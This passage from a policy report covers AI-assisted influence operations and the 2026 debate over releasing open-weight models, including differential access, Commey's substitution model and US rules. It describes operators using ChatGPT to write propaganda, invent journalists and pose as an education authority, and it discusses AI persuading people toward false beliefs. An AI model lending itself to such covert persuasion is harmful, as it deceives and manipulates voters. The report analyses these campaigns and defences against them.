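The Rybar campaign was close to a natural experiment. An operator produced seven posts from a single prompt, and six accounts on X, with between 827 and more than 600,000 followers, published them. The same model wrote all the posts for the same purpose, but the most successful got more than 150,000 views and the least successful got 57, a difference of more than 2,600 times. By comparison, choosing the best replies in the British experiment made the small Llama model about 1.5 times as persuasive.

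To see why reach can matter more, let R be the number of people who see an invitation to chat, s the share who accept and e the average change in opinion. Then

total change = R × s × e.

Suppose 100,000 people see the invitation and 0.5 percent accept. A model with a six-point effect produces a total change of 3,000 points, and a nine-point model produces 4,500. If the operator keeps the weaker model but shows the invitation to a million similar people, the total is 30,000. The acceptance rate is also uncertain. Participants in the experiments had signed up for a survey, whereas few people may want to discuss politics with a stranger's chatbot for nine minutes.

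The October operations got further by using the audiences of established institutions. The Russian operators said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and persuaded schools to hold events about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement sided with the Nazis and killed Poles and Jews. A Peruvian news outlet reported on one such event. Polish media picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested barring Bandera's supporters from entering the country.

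OpenAI rated the operation five on a six-level scale of impact, the highest rating it had given, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*. The operation depended on deceiving schools and exploiting an old grievance, and AI-written propaganda was a minor part of it. The operators' reports are poor evidence of their success, because they had asked ChatGPT to find events they could falsely take credit for.

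The Iranian operation invented seven journalists and got about a dozen outlets to publish or republish nearly 100 articles. It also wrote batches of political comments, but OpenAI found little sign that many people engaged with them, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*. The operators used ChatGPT to polish the articles and write pitches to editors, so better text can sometimes help a campaign find an audience. The number of published articles doesn't measure how many people read them or changed their minds.

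These cases may understate the future risk, since most used AI to write articles, posts and comments. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite reports that covert operations have begun using AI to hold conversations. A campaign that can answer every reply in a busy online discussion doesn't have to lure people to a chatbot.

### Using AI to correct false beliefs

Conversation can also help people give up false beliefs. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, had 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with GPT-4 Turbo. The model responded to the evidence each person found convincing. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months.

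A general fact-check can't answer every version of a theory, but a model can respond to the version a person believes and keep supplying evidence for as long as they have questions. The models in the political experiments were persuasive for a similar reason. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues cite other research in which AI persuaded people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, so a developer can't remove a model's ability to mislead people without weakening its ability to correct them.

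Open weights could help defenders. A health charity could run a small model that answers questions about vaccines in a local language, without sending private conversations to a technology company. However, the charity would have the same trouble reaching people as a propagandist. The people in the conspiracy experiment had agreed to take part, but the firmest believers may avoid a chatbot meant to correct them. False stories can also spread to people who never asked for them.

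### What would count as a patch?

Unlike a software patch, which works the same way on every machine that installs it, a correction has to reach each person separately, and that person may not believe it. People also forget corrections, and new false stories keep appearing.

The exposure formula can also be misleading before an election. It would count the days from when a false story reaches someone (A) to when that person accepts a correction (D(i)), but the story's effect also depends on when the vote is. If the story appears three days before the vote and is corrected four days after it appears, the correction comes too late to affect that person's vote. A story that appears six months earlier gives defenders more time, and its influence may fade even if nobody corrects it.

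Warning people in advance could help with late stories, because the warning can come before any particular falsehood appears. But the evidence for simple warnings is discouraging. Participants in the study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and it still persuaded them. The study had no unwarned comparison group, so the warning may have reduced the effect somewhat. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also cite research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not make them less persuasive.

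AI can make fact-checking much faster, as the British study's ratings of more than 466,000 claims show. But fact-checkers can examine a public article more easily than a private chat, and they still have to get their findings to the people who heard the claims. They also can't refute a one-sided argument made entirely of facts.

Platforms can remove a whole network of linked accounts at once, whether the posts came from ChatGPT, a self-run model or a person. They can also tell users more about who is posting. In the Iranian operation, a platform's public location information showed that a supposed Western journalist's accounts were based in Iran. Both measures reduce future reach but don't change the minds of people who have already read the posts.

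A messaging service could also limit how quickly an account sends long replies. In the debating experiment, such a limit removed the models' advantage over the best human persuaders. The models could still do harm, because one operator could run thousands of conversations at once, each at about the level of an elite debater.

The nearest thing to a central update is a change to a popular hosted chatbot. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and some social media users ask one to settle arguments. If a chatbot is repeating a false story, its developer can correct the answer for everyone who asks later. The developer could also use this control to favor a candidate, and would reach far more people than any of the campaigns OpenAI has banned. Vargiu and Nai therefore argue that companies should probably have to disclose what they train their models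 to achieve. This rule could help outsiders notice a political slant in a major chatbot, but it would be very hard to enforce against a network like CopyCop that runs its own copy of a model.

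## Two proposals for release: open weights now, or defenders first

In July 2026, a political fight broke out in Washington over who should be able to run powerful models on their own machines. Moonshot, a Chinese developer, had just announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American ones at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was weighing action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories suspected of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

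### The open letter

Twenty-five companies and groups, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published an open letter on July 24 opposing a crackdown. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were not among them, and The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* pointed out that these three would gain most from restrictions. Google and OpenAI signed that weekend, and by August 3 the letter had more than 270 signatories. Some signatories, including Microsoft, Google and the Linux Foundation, already had access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing.

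Microsoft's letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) asks policymakers to give startups and researchers more computing power, invest in shared datasets and testing tools, and avoid premature restrictions on open models. Its signatories also want the government to treat distillation as a normal technique and use narrower laws against people who abuse it. They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of the weights and can't easily trace or reverse modified versions.

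The security argument for open weights is that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect and simulate attacks. If many teams have such a model, they can find and fix more flaws. Relying on a few closed models also creates single points of failure, and outsiders may not notice when one fails.

This shows that defenders need a capable model, but not that it has to be open. A vetted defender can get the same ability from a hosted model, unless its safeguards block the work, as they did for Hugging Face. The signatories' comparison with open-source software is also imperfect, because a programmer who repairs shared code can send the repair to everyone, but a researcher who finds that a released model helps criminals can't change the criminals' copies.

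### Amodei's reply

On July 27 Anthropic published a reply by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and he called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but wouldn't stop criminals from using those models.

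Amodei instead wants the government to keep powerful chips out of China, act against large-scale distillation, and require safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The testing would have to be global to be effective. Amodei thinks China might cooperate at least on preventing AI-designed biological weapons, which threaten it too.

The main disagreement is over whether broad access helps defenders more than attackers. Amodei thinks the opposite is at least as likely. In his biology example, a capable model might help someone weaponize a virus quickly, while defense would take years of practical work. The history of COVID-19 vaccines supports his point about defense, but his point about attackers is still a prediction.

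Both sides therefore reject a general ban but disagree about the burden of proof. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", while Amodei wants testing for dangers in advance. Waiting for harm is more reasonable with a hosted model, because its developer can still withdraw it.

The AI researcher David Krueger told Canada's House of Commons that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe (quoted in Zhang 2026, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*). Anthropic could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction. A rule requiring proof of safety could block that model as well as its open-weight competitors.

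### What the companies stand to gain

Nvidia sells chips to companies that run open models, and Anthropic sells access to closed ones. David Sacks accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture", according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026), meaning that it uses fear of AI to win strict rules that only it can easily follow. Amodei supports exempting less capable models from testing, which weakens this charge, at least for small startups. But the chip controls would hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors and reduce Nvidia's sales.

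Some signatories have interests on both sides. OpenAI and Google still depend on closed models, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). Amazon signed even though it is Anthropic's largest investor, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026). Its cloud business can earn money from either kind of model. The delivery company DoorDash, another signatory, uses Chinese open-weight models.

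Commey explains how private interests can lead to too much restriction or too much openness. A developer that keeps its model closed collects subscription fees but doesn't bear the losses from attacks that defenders could have prevented with access to the model. Publishing the weights may help a developer win users or undercut a competitor, while misuse harms strangers.

### Differential access

Project Glasswing is one example of a broader policy called differential access, in which developers deliberately give defenders better access to AI hacking skills than attackers can get. The policy has three forms, depending on how dangerous the model is:

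- **Promote access.** The developer publishes a low-risk model or pays defenders to adopt it.
- **Manage access.** Verified defenders get more of a riskier model's abilities than the public does.
- **Deny by default.** Only a few organizations can use the most dangerous models. The developer can still help others by running the model itself, for example by simulating a hostile state's attack on a company and reporting the weaknesses it finds.

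For a weak model, this policy and the open letter can lead to the same decision. For a stronger model, the developer has to judge how many people depend on each defender and whether that defender can use the model securely. A company that makes a phone's operating system would rate highly on both. A water utility is just as critical to its customers but may have nobody who can run the model.

Supporters of differential access admit that it has serious limits. Vetting is slow and expensive, and it can widen the gap between rich and poor organizations. Thieves have a reason to target the chosen defenders, and if an attacker steals or builds a similar model, everyone left out will be unprepared. Supporters also accept that nobody yet knows which AI-enabled attacks are serious enough to justify the effort. They acknowledge that ordinary measures, such as asking for a second proof of identity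 at login, sometimes protect people better than AI does.

### Whom does withholding delay?

Withholding a model delays only those who can't get something similar elsewhere. Commey turns this idea into a mathematical model with three groups:

- sophisticated attackers (S), who can build, steal or secretly buy a substitute;
- defenders (D), meaning the many separate organizations and maintainers who protect systems;
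- opportunistic attackers (O), who use a capability only when a public release makes it easy.

Let λ(i) be the rate at which group i finds an adequate substitute, so that its average wait is 1/λ(i) years. The chance that a member of the group still has none after t years is e^(−λ(i)t). If q(i) is how useful the model is to that group, publishing the weights today increases the group's expected capability at time t by

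G(i) = q(i) × e^(−λ(i)t).

In Commey's illustrative baseline, sophisticated attackers wait an average of 1.05 years for a substitute for the withheld model, and defenders wait 1.43. After one year, 39 percent of these attackers and 50 percent of the defenders would still have no substitute, so if the model is equally useful to both groups, release adds more to the defenders' capability than to the attackers'. Commey's main result is that withholding gives sophisticated attackers an advantage in access exactly when the rate at which they obtain substitutes, λ(S), is greater than the defenders' rate, λ(D).

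The result reverses if defenders find substitutes faster. With λ(S) = 0.2 and λ(D) = 1.5, release adds about 3.7 times as much to the attackers' capability as to the defenders'. Even if defenders find substitutes more slowly, they can lose from release if the model is much more useful for attack than for defense.

Opportunistic attackers have almost no other source, so λ(O) is close to zero and they gain nearly the full capability. Release can therefore help defenders catch up with hostile states while also creating many new criminals. On balance, it does more good than harm over the period if

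w(D) × G(D) > w(S) × G(S) + w(O) × G(O) + I.

Here w(D) is the protection defenders get from each unit of capability, w(S) and w(O) are the harm each group of attackers does with each unit, and I is the harm from being unable to recall the weights. Withholding works best when sophisticated attackers have few alternatives and easy access would lead to a lot of casual misuse. It works badly when a hostile state already has an equivalent model and the excluded defenders don't.

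Commey also compared four policies under 2,048 combinations of assumed values. Immediate release with safeguards did best in 44 percent of them, a defenders' head start followed by release in 31 percent, permanent control in 18 percent and release with minimal restrictions in 7 percent. These shares aren't probabilities, because they depend on the ranges Commey chose. With wider ranges, permanent control did best in 32 percent. Nobody has measured the most important inputs, including how long each group takes to find a substitute.

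### When faster defense reverses the answer

Suppose a new model can find a flaw in a program that many organizations run, each in its own version. The developer can publish the weights today, or give them to a vetted half of the organizations now and publish them on day 90. After a public release, attackers need 10 days to build an attack. If the vetted organizations get the weights first, sophisticated attackers use a substitute and have their attack ready on day 30, but opportunistic attackers aren't ready until day 100. An unprotected organization loses $100 a day to sophisticated attackers once they have an attack, and $300 a day to opportunistic attackers once they have one.

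| Days an organization needs to protect itself | Average loss, open now | Loss per vetted organization | Loss per excluded organization | Average loss, defenders first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | $20,000 | $3,000 | $27,000 | $15,000 |
| 20 | $4,000 | $0 | $11,000 | $5,500 |

Defenders first is better if organizations need 60 days, but immediate release is better if they need less than about 27. If they need 20, for example, immediate release exposes everyone for just 10 days. Under the defenders-first plan, the excluded half can't start work until day 90, however fast it is, and sophisticated attackers have been active since day 30.

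Coverage matters as much as speed. With a 20-day response, releasing to defenders first is again the better option if the developer can vet more than about 64 percent of the organizations. Broad coverage is easier with a program like Firefox, because one vetted maker can write a patch for all its users, including those who never had access to the model.

Commey's baseline sets a stricter test for open release. If defenders and attackers get the weights at the same time, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders a head start only when defenders put the model to use sooner than sophisticated attackers do.

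### When a rival releases a similar model

GLM-5.3 appeared less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Whether a delay that short is useful depends on how quickly the chosen defenders act. Suppose they need m days on average, and each defender who hasn't finished has the same chance of finishing on any given day. With a head start of τ days, the share who finish in time is 1 − e^(−τ/m), provided no attacker gets a substitute sooner.

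| Average time to deploy protection | Two-week head start | Five-month head start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 63% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 months | 21% | 92% |
| 1 year | 4% | 34% |

One developer's delay in releasing a model can help defenders even if a rival soon catches up, but it does little for organizations that take a year to act. It also fails if attackers find substitutes early. In one of Commey's examples, defenders need two years on average, attackers find a substitute in three months, and the head start lasts a year. Only 11 percent of defenders finish before the attackers are ready, and even an unlimited head start would hardly raise that figure.

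Once a rival publishes comparable weights, continuing to restrict the original model does much less to stop attackers and may still deprive defenders of a useful tool. Commey's model represents this situation poorly because attackers and defenders in it find substitutes independently. The release of GLM-5.3 gave defenders and attackers the same substitute on the same day, including opportunistic attackers who would otherwise have had none.

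Even when a model's weights are public, not everyone can run it. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights on July 27, eleven days after opening hosted access, but recommends running the model on at least 64 specialized chips. Few small organizations or petty criminals have that much hardware, though they may be able to pay someone else to run it for them.

### Who counts as a defender?

AI companies decide most of these cases themselves. Pesoli and colleagues contrast a small, closed group with OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber, which the company planned to expand to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. A larger program reaches more independent researchers, but it also gives attackers more accounts to steal.

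Small organizations may struggle under either proposal. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) argues that open weights prevent gatekeepers from abusing their power, but that hardware costs usually limit local users to smaller, weaker models. A clinic might neither qualify for the restricted model nor be able to afford the hardware to run an equally capable open one. It would then depend on software makers and security firms to pass on the benefits.

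Another problem for defenders abroad is that Washington can interrupt their access, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June. The Context's *GLM-5.2 Goes Fully Open* (2026) describes the advantage of open weights as "supply certainty", since nobody can remotely switch off a downloaded copy, but the user has to pay for computing and security. The American government worries about its own suppliers too. Commey cites a presidential memorandum from June that tells agencies to prevent vendors from disabling or substantially changing national security systems on their own.

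A possible compromise is to let vetted emergency responders keep a private copy of a model on their own machines without publishing the weights. Commey suggests this for critical infrastructure, along with an emergency mode on hosted models for responders whose identity the provider has already checked. But every private copy is another target for thieves, and a single leak would have much the same effect as open release.

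### Releasing weights on conditions

Z.ai made a milder compromise with GLM-5.3, delaying the release of its weights by two weeks. It then released them under the MIT license, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. That license lets anyone use, modify and sell the model as long as they keep the copyright notice, so Z.ai's restrictions effectively ended with the delay.

A stricter license could forbid hacking, but someone willing to break computer crime laws would probably ignore it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) acknowledges that license terms are hard to enforce. For models that pass a danger threshold but have clear scientific value, it recommends limiting downloads to researchers whose credentials the developer has checked. This gives outsiders some of the freedom of open weights, but the developer must still trust every recipient to keep the files secure.

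A delay would also be more useful if it ended when defenders had made enough progress rather than on a fixed date. Commey proposes milestones such as tested patches, protected systems and coverage of important open-source software. If defenders need two months on average, waiting until 80 percent have finished would take about 97 days, nearly seven times as long as Z.ai waited. Z.ai would have had a commercial reason not to wait that long, because a competitor could release first.

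Developers can also publish weights with safeguards switched on. Skilled attackers can remove these safeguards, but the safeguards are still worthwhile if the casual misuse they deter outweighs the legitimate work they obstruct. GLM-5.3's safeguards are so weak that they probably deter few people.

### What governments had adopted

By early December the United States was relying mainly on voluntary measures. Under an August framework, developers of closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities are supposed to submit them for government testing before release. Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*, reports that open-weight models from American companies are exempt. The exemption may encourage American alternatives to Chinese models, but it is backward from a safety standpoint because mistakes with published weights are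 the hardest to correct.

In September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed an accord with President Trump that relies largely on voluntary steps, such as safety checks by internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The signatories included leaders from both sides of July's dispute.

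Congress has shown more interest in promoting American open models than in restricting them. In September it advanced a bill to encourage their use and publicize the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*, 2026). In November a congressional report recommended building up American open models. Uren (2026), in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*, praises that idea but finds the report vague about the security risks of Chinese models. On OpenRouter, a service that directs requests to different models, 60 percent of American usage in August went to open-weight models, most of them Chinese.

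House Republicans hope to pass a separate bill before the new Congress meets on January 3. It would establish CAISI in law and give it $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029, according to Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026). Democrats will then control both houses, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that their AI policy is still unclear. The software industry is already lobbying to keep open models available. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) warns that rules penalizing them would favor closed systems and let other countries take the lead.

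The European Union's AI Act and a California law, SB 53, require developers to disclose information about their models or how they manage risks. Zhang found that government rules on dangerous misuse had mostly gone no further than this kind of transparency. British and American agencies recognize that restricting the release of weights is one of the strongest safeguards, but governments have no clear procedure for deciding when to use it.

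China requires security assessments for some public AI services at home while promoting open-source AI abroad. American chip controls may slow the training of new Chinese models, but they can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model it has already trained.
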